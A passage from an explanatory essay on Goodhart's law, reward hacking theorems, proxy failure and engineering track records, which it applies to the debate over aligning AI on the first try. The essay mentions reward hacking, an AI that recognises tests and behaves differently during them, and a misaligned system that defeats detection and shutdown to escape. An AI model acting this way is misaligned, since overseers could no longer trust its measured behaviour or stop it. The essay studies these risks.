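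Dependence between a reward model's errors and true performance may also explain why true performance can fall when developers optimise hard against a small learned reward model. Experiments have found such falls, although Kwa and colleagues saw no clear heavy tails in the reward models they tested. They suspect that answers with high errors tend to have features that people dislike.

### How often decline appears, and when to stop

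In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often the true reward declines as a proxy is optimised harder. They used small simulated decision problems, such as finding a route across a grid or avoiding a cliff edge. For each problem, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with another random reward to make a series of proxies. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below a peak it had reached earlier.

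That percentage depends on how they made the proxies, some of which were nearly copies of the true reward and some nearly unrelated to it, so it isn't an estimate of how often real projects go wrong. The explanation for the decline applies more broadly.

Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction of travel through it. The effect is like that of a walker in a room whose true goal is to get as far north as possible, but who follows a proxy instruction to go north-east. She makes progress north until she hits a wall that runs east-south-east. Sliding along it still takes her further in the north-east direction, because she gains more eastward than she loses northward, so she follows the instruction and drifts south.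 Each new wall tends to turn her further from the proxy's direction, which is why decline in the true goal becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

The same picture gives a stopping rule. Suppose the builders know that the true direction lies within some angle θ of the proxy. While the path stays within 90° − θ of the proxy, no possible true reward is falling. Beyond that, at least one could be. The builders should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum possible rate. The walker's instructions are 45° off, so she should stop at the wall.

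The rule prevented decline in every simulated case, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that it gives the best worst-case result along a given path. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem, because the true reward would often have kept rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the builders underestimate θ.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that a strong Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, because the conditions for milder outcomes are narrow, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The stopping rule requires a trustworthy bound on the proxy's error, so their claim about the breaking point looks sound for systems whose developers have no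 such bound. Their claim about the default goes further than the mathematics, because the theorems establish which errors are dangerous but not how common those errors are. Neither the simulated problems nor the tested reward models suggest that harm is the usual result.

### Proxy failure as a general pattern

Goodhart's law started in monetary economics, and people have rediscovered it in many other fields. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that these cases share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. A regulator (any system with an apparent goal) rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. The agents can produce the proxy in several ways, some of which don't serve the goal.

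In Hanoi in 1902, French officials wanted fewer rats and paid residents one cent for each tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. When the programme ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

John and colleagues see the same structure where nobody intends to cheat. The brain uses sweetness as a proxy for nutrition when it learns what to eat, and bursts of the chemical dopamine as a proxy for successful learning. Addiction exploits the second proxy. Peahens choose mates by their displays, a proxy for fitness. On social media, clicks are a proxy for how much people enjoy what they see.

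Their central proposition is that using an imperfect proxy creates pressure for it to drift away from the goal. The proxy drifts only if nothing in the system counterbalances that pressure, and even then the failure may be partial. One of the team gave competitive markets as an example of a constraint in a 2023 interview with the University of Bonn. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the term more narrowly, for cases where maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. The distinction matters when selecting the top scorer from 1,000 candidates. If the winner scores 4.6 but is worth 2.3, the proxy has diverged from the goal, but choosing that winner was still a good decision.

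The account's breadth is also its weakness, because almost any outcome fits the claim that drift occurs whenever the pressure exceeds the constraints. One still has to find out which was stronger. The results on tails and dependence are more useful here because they identify measurable properties of the error.

A commentary published with the article objects to its treatment of goals, arguing that ideas such as justice or hygiene have never had a single correct measure and that problems arise when people treat one chosen standard as the whole idea. It also disputes the Hanoi story, interpreting the counting of dead rats as one of many exploitative practices by which the French tried to build an ideal new France in Asia, rather than as a faulty proxy for pest control. If so, one can't say how far the count missed its goal without first deciding what the goal was and whose it was. The calculations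 with V and X avoid this difficulty by assuming that each candidate has a definite true value. That assumption is reasonable for a cow's health or a bridge's strength, but much less so when developers want an AI system to be "helpful".

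## How much information a safe objective needs

An objective can be wrong even when its scores have no random error, because the people who write it may leave out things they care about. Whether that matters depends on what they leave out, how hard a system optimises the rest, and whether anyone can change the objective during optimisation.

### Attributes left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person is better off when any of the world's several attributes rises, but the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The person can include only some of the attributes in the objective, which the robot then maximises.

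Their example is a program that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. The total value is the sum of all four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement each start at 3 and the other two at 6.4 (these starting values are invented), for a total of 18.8. As the program raises revenue and engagement, the other two fall, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. The program keeps raising revenue and engagement until each is about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

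Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that is included. This would raise the objective, so the process would not yet have converged.

In the example, the harm is limited because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. A second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far.

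Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first of these conditions. Suppose two attributes share a budget, so adding a unit to one removes a unit from the other. The first unit gained is worth 0.5 and each later one is worth half the one before, while the first unit lost is worth 1 and each later one is worth twice the one before. Moving ten units from the omitted attribute to the mentioned one then gains about 1 in value and loses 1,023. If every unit were worth the same, the move would leave the total value unchanged and the theorem wouldn't apply.

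The harm also disappears if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, because any gain in the objective is then a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this difficult in practice, since the robot would have to avoid affecting a large number of attributes, some of them unknown.

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. The designers of the recommendation program chose well at first, because revenue and engagement were scarce and worth more than the diversity and well-being lost to them. Their choice became wrong only when all four attributes reached 5, so with frequent enough checks they could have stopped the program at the best possible total. In general, a person who keeps switching the objective to the attributes that currently matter most gets steady improvement, at least until those attributes matter no more than the rest. This works only if the robot moves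 slowly compared with the checks and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. With the worst such robot, no option is better than switching it off immediately.

### Proxies that can never backfire

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked a stricter question in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, one that does not involve diminishing returns or shared resources. They call a proxy and a true reward *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the proxy can lower the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans some combination of three rooms and earns a fixed reward for each one it cleans.

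| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Can a higher proxy score go with a worse result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen alone |

As a rule of thumb, omissions from the proxy are harmless here if together they matter less than any single thing it includes.

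The safe cases in the table are no longer safe once the robot may choose at random. In the first row, for example, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, has a higher proxy score than one that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 50% of days (0.6 against 0.5), but a lower true value (0.6 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include all stochastic ones, meaning those that may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) As with the walker in the previous section, each reward is a direction of travel, and unless two directions coincide, some small step goes forward along one and backward along the other. Allowing random choices makes small changes in policy possible in every direction. Considering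 only policies with near-best proxy scores doesn't help, because there is still room for small steps among them.

If the set of policies is finite, such as all the policies in a finite environment that never choose at random, there is always a proxy that is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction: the result fails if all the policies lie on a single line when one plots how often each takes each action in each situation. Non-constant rewards can rank the points on a line in only two ways, one the reverse of the other, so any two that are not equivalent rank the policies in opposite orders.

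The definition is very demanding because it counts even tiny reversals and policies that training would almost never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. This policy would have a low proxy score and an enormous true value, which is enough to make the proxy hackable, but nobody needs to worry about it. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and warn that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

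Comparing fewer policies can also remove the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers a set of just two policies, the reference policy and the best policy according to a repaired proxy, on which that proxy is unhackable. This guarantee is much weaker, but it may be enough for builders who only want to know whether the new system is an improvement.

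Tolerating small reversals also helps. Suppose a proxy's reward for each step is off by at most 0.01, and about 100 steps count towards the total. Each policy's proxy total is then within 1 of its true total, so switching to a policy with a higher proxy total can lower the true total by at most 2. If builders can accept a loss of 2, the theorem doesn't rule out using this proxy.

Errors in a system's model of its environment are less forgiving. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a system which plans with an imperfect model faces the same impossibility even when its reward is correct. The paper then calculates how far ahead the system can plan before the model and the real environment could favour opposite policies by more than some tolerance ε each. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a model whose next-step probabilities are wrong by at most δ, the safe horizon is

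H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps.

### A minimum number of bits

These results don't establish how much information a designer has to convey, but a more recent theorem on specification complexity sets a minimum.

The designer's true reward gives each possible outcome, meaning a whole course of events, a value of at most 1. The designer writes a proxy reward without knowing which outcomes the environment will make attainable. A capable agent, which knows the environment completely, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer wants the expected true reward to reach some safety threshold.

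The baseline for comparison is what a capable agent would achieve by maximising a proxy that contained no information about the true reward, plus half a standard deviation. The theorem is meant for cases where this baseline is near zero, because most outcomes that a capable agent could bring about would be terrible for people. Clumsy or random behaviour is much safer in this model, since it tends to leave the world roughly as it is.

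Let t be the threshold, b the baseline, and p the greatest expected probability that a capable agent could attain any given outcome if it tried. The proxy must then carry at least

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence, as in the penalty from the previous section. With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, it comes to 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

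A restaurant example shows where the two factors come from. A diner receives one of a million menus. Each menu has an endless list of dishes, and one dish in a hundred is safe. The designer doesn't know which menu will arrive, so she has to mark the dishes on all of them beforehand, and the diner orders the dish with the highest mark. For the order to be safe at least half the time, the marks must carry at least 2.33 bits per menu on average. For it to be safe every time, they must carry about 6.6 bits per menu. Nearly all of this information goes unused, because the diner sees only one menu.

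2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph and far less than an ordinary training dataset. The comparison overstates a dataset's contribution a little, because only information about what people value counts. Raters choosing between pairs of answers provide at most one bit per choice, so they would need to make at least 2.33 million choices to supply all the information. That is a lot of work but feasible. The theorem becomes an obstacle only if p is far smaller, such as one in 10¹⁵, where the minimum is about 290 terabytes.

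The paper presenting the theorem suggests that a safe objective would need a prohibitive amount of information in practice. In its example of a coding agent, an outcome is the complete record of future prompts, data and logs. The paper assumes that specifying one such record could take terabytes. Any one record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the proxy would have to cover perhaps millions or billions of alternatives.

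The first part of that estimate is doubtful. The divergence term depends on how many bits it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to write one down. If one record in a hundred were safe, fewer than seven bits would identify a safe one, however long the records were. A terabyte would be needed only if about one record in 2 to the power of eight trillion were safe. The share could conceivably be that small if the possible records included every string of random characters, but a short rule could then exclude most of the unsafe ones, and the theorem doesn't account for such a rule.

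### Patterns in what people want

The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. In the restaurant, the designer therefore can't write "avoid anything with peanuts" once and have it apply to every menu.

Real preferences have patterns, and learned models are good at finding patterns. The addition network that Belrose and Pope discuss learned to add from 992 answers, which amount to about 14,000 bits. Listing the answers to all 100 million possible problems would have taken about 1.4 billion bits if the answers had been independent of one another. People's preferences are surely less regular than addition, but the independence assumption would describe them fairly only if they were almost completely irregular.

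The paper includes a second version of the theorem that addresses this reply. Outcomes are divided into known groups, every outcome in a group has the same reward, and rewards are independent only between groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the probability that the agent can attain a group, which in the deterministic case means attaining at least one outcome in it. The paper argues that p needn't be much larger than before, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together.

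That last assumption greatly affects the minimum. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If either all of them are attainable or none are, p stays at one in a million and the minimum stays at 2.33 million bits. If they are independent, the agent can attain at least one of them 63% of the time, and the minimum falls to less than four bits. Real groups presumably lie between these extremes. When the minimum is low, the theorem no longer rules out that a few bits would be enough, but it doesn't prove that they would be.

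The bound is therefore strong evidence against trying to make a powerful system safe with a list of approved outcomes. It is much weaker evidence against an objective that captures a general concept, and the paper that proves the theorem leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. A learned concept would still have to be accurate for the unusual outcomes that a capable agent can reach, which is also where a proxy with heavy-tailed errors does worst.

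### Stopping short of the maximum

The theorem also assumes full maximisation, and relaxing that assumption changes the conclusion. The same authors prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Even if a proxy can carry only a tiny amount of information about the true reward, some such proxy beats uninformed behaviour at some limited level of optimisation pressure. The only condition is that policies that look equally good without that information sometimes differ in true value.

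An invented example shows how the same proxy can both help and do harm. Suppose 500,000 policies have a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.6, another 500,000 have a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.8, and one catastrophic policy has a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 0. The agent picks each policy with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimisation pressure. This rule best balances a high proxy score against a KL penalty for departing from uniform random choice.

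| Optimisation pressure λ | Average proxy score | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.007 |

Moderate pressure mostly shifts the agent from worse ordinary policies to better ones. Under stronger pressure, the catastrophic policy's huge score outweighs its rarity. Builders who watched only the proxy score would see it improve at every step. Goldilocks' law guarantees that a useful level of pressure exists for some proxy, but it doesn't provide a method for finding it.

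Developers already limit optimisation in roughly this way with KL penalties or by stopping training early. They also usually freeze a system's weights before release. A frozen system isn't explicitly maximising any objective while people use it, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The paper presenting the theorem notes the worry that such systems might behave as though they were maximising one, and leaves open when that would be dangerous.

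### Answering questions as they arise

The bound also holds only if the designer finishes the objective before the agent learns what is attainable. If she could see the menu after it arrived, she would need to mark only that menu, and the minimum would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

The paper that proves the theorem suggests learning preferences during use for much the same reason. The designer can give feedback while watching the agent act, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up evidence from its surroundings about what the designer wants. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of changing the objective as conditions change. Both work only if the agent asks before it does anything irreversible, the designer can judge the options, and the agent doesn't interfere with her ability to correct it.

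Aligning a system through dialogue can also take a great deal of communication. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as agents communicating until they approximately agree on a set of tasks. They can reach agreement with probability as close to 1 as desired, but for agents with limited computing power, the amount of communication can grow exponentially with the size of the task space, the number of tasks and the number of agents. A designer who wants to limit communication therefore has reason to seek agreement on a few consequential choices instead of on everything the system might do.

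## How often human engineering reaches its targets

Engineers rarely try to specify every acceptable outcome in advance. They build something, test it and revise it, and in many fields someone counts the results. They hit their targets almost always or almost never, depending on the field and the definition of success.

| Activity | Definition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline flights, 2021–2025 | Failure: an accident kills someone | 1 in 5.6 million flights |
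| American bridges in service | Failure: the bridge collapses | About 1 in 4,700 per year |
| Orbital launches of all rockets, 2024 | Failure: the launch fails | 8 of 259 |
| First flights of new rockets since 2010 | Failure: the launch fails | 18 of 40 |
| Mars landings, 1971–2021 | Success: the lander works on the surface for more than a few minutes | 10 of 16 |
| Drug candidates, 2011–2020 | Success: a drug that enters human trials wins American approval | About 8% |
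| Large projects | Success: the project meets its budget, schedule and promised benefits | About 0.5% |

Much of this spread depends on when the counting starts. An airline flight uses a design that has already flown thousands of times, whereas a drug candidate enters the count before anyone knows whether it works in people. The failure rate for drugs would be far lower if the count started at approval, and the rate for aircraft would be far higher if it started at the first sketch.

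### Airliners

The airline figure comes from IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Its count covers commercial flights in aircraft of at least 5,700 kilograms and leaves out test flights, so a new model that crashes during development doesn't affect the rate.

Other definitions give different totals for the same year. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, counted four in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, which covers only scheduled flights. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three. It leaves out the year's deadliest accident, the crash of Air India Flight 171, which killed 241 people on board, because Boeing excludes any accident whose cause investigators have not yet determined. The aircraft was a Boeing 787, and Boeing's table still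 shows no 787 lost in an accident.

Even by the least favourable count, flying is extremely safe, and it took decades to make it so. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman, 2025) reports that jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969. At the 1959 rate, the 38.7 million flights of 2025 would have produced more than 1,300 fatal accidents. Safety continued to improve after 1969, and according to MIT News, a passenger boarding a flight is now about 39 times safer than in 1968–1977.

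Aircraft design explains only part of this reliability. IATA member airlines had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. Members must pass a safety audit, so some of the gap may exist because safer airlines join. Still, reliability also comes from maintenance, training and accident investigation, though countries completed only 63% of the accident reports required of them for 2019–2023.

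### New rockets

New rockets have no such history. Seradata's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025), based on the company's launch database, gives the failures on each of their first five flights. The second row below uses the same data but includes only rockets that had reached a fifth flight.

| Rockets counted | 1st flight | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All new rockets since 2010 | 18 of 40 | 7 of 26 | 1 of 18 | 2 of 13 | 0 of 12 |
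| Those with five flights | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The first row exaggerates how much rockets improve, because companies whose rockets keep failing tend to give up and drop out of the later columns. The survivors were better from the start, with a third of their first flights failing compared with about half for the rest. They also improved, but the numbers are small, and twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%. CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* reports that Vulcan, which had two successes in Seradata's table, later failed on its fifth flight.

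The first flights of new rockets don't seem to have become much safer over the history of spaceflight. After the first Falcon 1 crashed in 2006, The Space Review counted the first launches of earlier rocket families and found 21 failures in 48, or 44%. An older article, Seradata's *Analysis and Data*, reported three failures in ten first flights since 2000, which seemed to indicate progress, but the rate since 2010 has been 45%. Success with one design also doesn't guarantee success with the next. Space Pioneer, a Chinese company, reached orbit on the first flight of its TL 2 rocket and then lost the larger TL 3 on its first flight, according to ECNS's *Probe underway into failure of rocket launch* (2026).

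Experience appears to help. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked at developers that had already made at least five successful launches. Their new rockets failed on 15 of 151 first and second flights, about 10%. The comparable figure from Seradata's table is 25 of 66, or 38%. But Cross and Vesely also counted major modifications of old rockets as new, which probably explains part of the difference.

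Cross and Vesely also explain why engineers' forecasts had been too optimistic. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the failure rates of individual parts into a failure rate for the whole, but the result usually applies to a mature rocket. A new rocket can also fail because of design errors, faulty installation or bad interactions between parts that nobody has tested together. For a hypothetical two-stage rocket, they estimate a 13% chance of failure on the first flight, falling to about 1.3% after ten flights. Using engines and boosters that have flown before lowers the first-flight estimate to 9%.

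Builders can also change what counts as success after the event. Isar Aerospace's Spectrum rocket flew for about 30 seconds in March 2025 before falling into the sea and exploding. The company's chief executive called the flight "a great success", while Seradata recorded it as a failure.

### Bridges, landers, drugs and budgets

The bridge figure is a 2015 estimate by Cook, Barr and Halling, equivalent to roughly 128 collapses a year among some 600,000 American bridges. An earlier study by Wardhana and Hadipriono found 503 failures from 1989 to 2000, or 42 a year, which suggests that many small collapses are missing from the collected records. Floods caused about half of the failures in that study. Collapses caused by errors in the designer's basic calculations are much rarer than either overall rate.

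Mars landers face conditions that nobody can fully reproduce on Earth. The count of sixteen includes only craft that entered the atmosphere, so it leaves out those lost on the way, such as the Soviet Mars 7, which missed the planet. The number of successes also depends on whether a lander has to work after touching down. Britain's Beagle 2 seems to have touched down intact in 2003, but at least one of its solar panels failed to unfold and it never made contact. NASA succeeded with nine of its ten landers, including the first, Viking 1, in 1976.

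The American biotechnology trade association BIO and its partners estimated that 7.9% of drugs entering clinical trials are eventually approved. They multiplied the success rates of successive stages, which were about 52% for the first phase of trials, 29% for the second, 58% for the third and 91% for the final review. Wong, Siah and Lo traced individual development programmes from 2000 to 2015 and arrived at 13.8%. Databases can miss candidates that companies abandon quietly, so both figures depend on how the researchers fill the gaps. Biologists often can't predict what a molecule will do in a human body, so companies try many and the trials eliminate most of them before approval.

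The project figure comes from Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which draws on more than 16,000 projects. About 48% kept to their budgets, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Bridges in this dataset cost on average about a quarter more than planned, so a bridge that counts as a success in the collapse statistics can still count as a failure in Flyvbjerg's. Whether a bridge stands depends mostly on physics that engineers understand, but whether it meets its budget also depends on contractors, politics and a forecast often made by people who wanted the project approved. Flyvbjerg has argued that his samples, if anything, overstate how well projects perform, because owners of well-run projects are more willing to share their data.

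### LIGO's error budget

Engineers sometimes reach targets that seem implausibly narrow. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, detects gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space sent out by violent events such as black hole collisions. Each observatory splits a laser beam between two arms four kilometres long and compares the light that returns. The first wave LIGO detected, on 14 September 2015, changed the relative length of the arms by at most about one part in 10²¹. Over four kilometres that is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly one four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

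LIGO's engineers reached their target with an error budget. They listed what could shake the mirrors or disturb the light, such as ground vibration, heat in the mirrors and their suspensions, and the random arrival of individual photons. They then calculated how much noise each source would add at each frequency. Independent noises combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest dominates. If three sources contributed 3, 4 and 12 units (invented figures), the total would be √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. Halving the largest would reduce the total to 7.8, but eliminating the smallest would only reduce it to 12.6. Engineers can therefore use the budget to decide what to fix next. If the measured noise exceeds the calculated total, the list is missing something, and they look for it.

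LIGO's first observing run, in 2002, fell far short of the design sensitivity. Engineers worked through one source of noise after another and reached the design sensitivity around the end of 2005. They could do this without any gravitational waves because they could measure the noise continuously and push the mirrors by known amounts to check the detector's response.

The first version of LIGO nevertheless shut down in 2010 without detecting anything. It had met its specification but not the goal behind it, because nobody knew how often detectable events occurred. The planned upgrade brought heavier mirrors, better suspensions and a more powerful laser. A detector three times as sensitive can detect events three times as far away, so it covers 27 times the volume of space.

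LIGO's managers also rehearsed a discovery in 2010 by secretly moving the mirrors to imitate a passing gravitational wave. The scientists found the signal, analysed it and wrote a paper before anyone told them it was artificial.

LIGO was chosen as an example because it worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often such projects succeed. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders, but other laboratories couldn't reproduce his results. LIGO does show how engineers can approach a tiny target in measurable steps.

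### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for much stronger steady winds. Engineers investigating for the federal government concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers of suspension bridges usually considered.

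Those designers used deflection theory to calculate how the cables and the weight of the deck share a load. The theory showed that long suspension bridges needed less stiffening than earlier engineers had assumed. An early plan for Tacoma had used trusses 25 feet deep. The consultant Leon Moisseiff replaced them with solid girders only 8 feet deep, which were cheaper and more elegant. The girders were adequate for traffic and a steady sideways push, but the theory didn't cover how a light, flexible deck would move in the wind.

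The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge bounced even before the bridge opened. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington tested models and suggested cutting holes in the girders or adding curved panels to smooth the airflow. The bridge fell within days, before anyone could make the changes. Its deck had been rippling up and down that morning, then began to twist after a cable fitting slipped.

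Textbooks often attribute the collapse to simple resonance, in which gusts or eddies match the bridge's natural rhythm. Billah and Scanlan showed in 1991 that this explanation doesn't fit. At that wind speed the deck would shed eddies about once a second, but it was twisting about once every five seconds. The twisting itself changed the airflow in a way that fed more energy into the twist, an effect engineers call flutter.

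Each swing multiplies the size of the twist by e^(−2πζ), where ζ measures damping, the loss of energy from the motion. Normally ζ is positive and the motion dies away. Suppose the structure contributes 0.005 to ζ and the wind contributes −0.015 (again invented figures). The total is −0.01, so each swing is about 6.5% larger than the last and the twist doubles every 11 swings, in slightly under a minute. Making the structure stronger against steady wind would not have made the total positive.

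Winds wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854, but by the 1930s engineers had stopped treating these collapses as relevant. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, they started testing models of new bridges in wind tunnels. Its replacement, which opened in 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep, is still in use.

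### What decides the outcome

A tested theory lets engineers predict how something will behave before they build it, but only in the respects the theory covers. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had such a theory, and the bridge failed in a way it didn't cover. Safety margins have a similar limitation. They allow for uncertainty in forces the designer has considered, such as the weight of trucks, but do little against a mechanism the designer has left out.

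Tests under real conditions can reveal such mechanisms, which is why builders learn so much from a rocket's first few flights. Testing helps most when builders can fail and try again. A drug company can lose nine candidates and still profit from the tenth, and LIGO's engineers could spend years with a detector that was too noisy. Builders also need to be able to tell whether a test has succeeded. LIGO's noise curve and a satellite's orbit are easy to check, but the benefits of a large project may take decades to appear and may never have been precisely defined.

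Engineers who lack good theory, realistic tests or repeated attempts can partly make up for it with one of the others. Drug developers have weak theory but can discard drugs that fail. Builders of Mars landers get few attempts, but they understand gravity, heat and parachutes well and can test most components on Earth. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after Apollo 10 had rehearsed the mission down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. The hardest case would be a project with weak theory, no realistic test and no second chance.

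### Whether AI is like a bridge

One side of the argument about AI starts by observing that most physically possible bridges would fall over, but a person could make steady money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. As with MacAskill's aimed gun, we can infer little about what competent builders will produce from the share of possible designs that are bad.

The usual answer is that engineers had to earn this confidence. People built bridges for thousands of years before engineers had exact models, and many of those bridges fell. On this view, nobody can yet sketch the AI equivalent of a bridge that stands, so the success of modern bridges can't be used to predict how a first superintelligence will turn out.

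Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI developers may not get thousands of years of trial and error. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes what they consider the central difficulty. There is a gap between an AI too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals and a superintelligence that would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try." Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could solve the problem with enough retries, but they object to attempting it when the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again.

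They compare AI to space probes and nuclear reactors, where skilled, well-funded teams have failed. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that AI is harder in two ways. First, the owners of a crashed Mars lander can try again after a few years and a few hundred million dollars. Second, reactor physicists know exactly where the danger begins: the reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split. Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI.

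The opposing view is that AI development proceeds in steps, so developers can study each system before building a slightly more capable one, and can use existing systems to help with safety research. *Labs lack the tools to course-correct* (Rogero, 2025) quotes MacAskill asking why anyone should be confident that such work won't be enough, especially if precautions against misbehaving AIs give developers more time. If faults appear early and gradually, AI is more like aviation, where the accident rate fell because investigators could learn from each crash.

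Rogero replies that a smooth path can still lead into different conditions. Engineers could fly ever larger rockets within the atmosphere and learn a lot about steering them. But if they knew nothing about orbital mechanics and pointed a rocket straight at the Moon, it would miss and lack the fuel to correct its course. In his analogy, space stands for the stage at which an AI could probably kill everyone. He suggests that the point of no return may come when AIs do essentially all AI research themselves. His argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody has yet invented the equivalent of orbital mechanics for AI. He highly doubts that developers could watch the process and correct its course, though he expects some critics to cite research on auditing AI systems as evidence that they could.

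The record of real rockets supports part of each argument. Rocket builders have always known orbital mechanics, yet nearly half of first flights fail, largely because of problems that appear only when the whole system flies. So even a good theory would leave a serious risk on the first attempt. But more than half of first flights succeed, and experienced developers succeed about nine times in ten, so near-certainty that AI developers will fail has to rest on the further claim that they have no theory at all. Still, a 10% failure rate would hardly be reassuring if failure meant extinction, and Adler considers even a 1–2% chance of extinction outlandishly high.

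Conditions that engineers can't rehearse also cause fewer failures than one might expect. NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. A test on Earth could have caught this, but the sensors were wired incorrectly during the test and nobody repeated it after correcting the wiring. Careful work beforehand can therefore reduce some of the risk in a first critical attempt. This is less reassuring for an AI that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

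Most failed first flights also harm nobody, because rocket builders plan for failure. When Spectrum lost control, an automatic safety system shut off its engines and the rocket fell into empty sea. The safety system didn't have to identify what had gone wrong, and engineers can test such a mechanism separately from the rocket. AI developers might similarly hope to detect a misaligned system and switch it off before it could escape, which would give them more than one attempt. Adler responds that the detection and shutdown scheme would then have to work the first time it mattered. He is torn because it seems possible to gain some robustness this way, but he wouldn't want to bet on it at such high stakes. The comparison with Spectrum holds only if the safety system is simpler than the system it controls and that system isn't trying to defeat it.

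## What natural selection achieves and where it falls short

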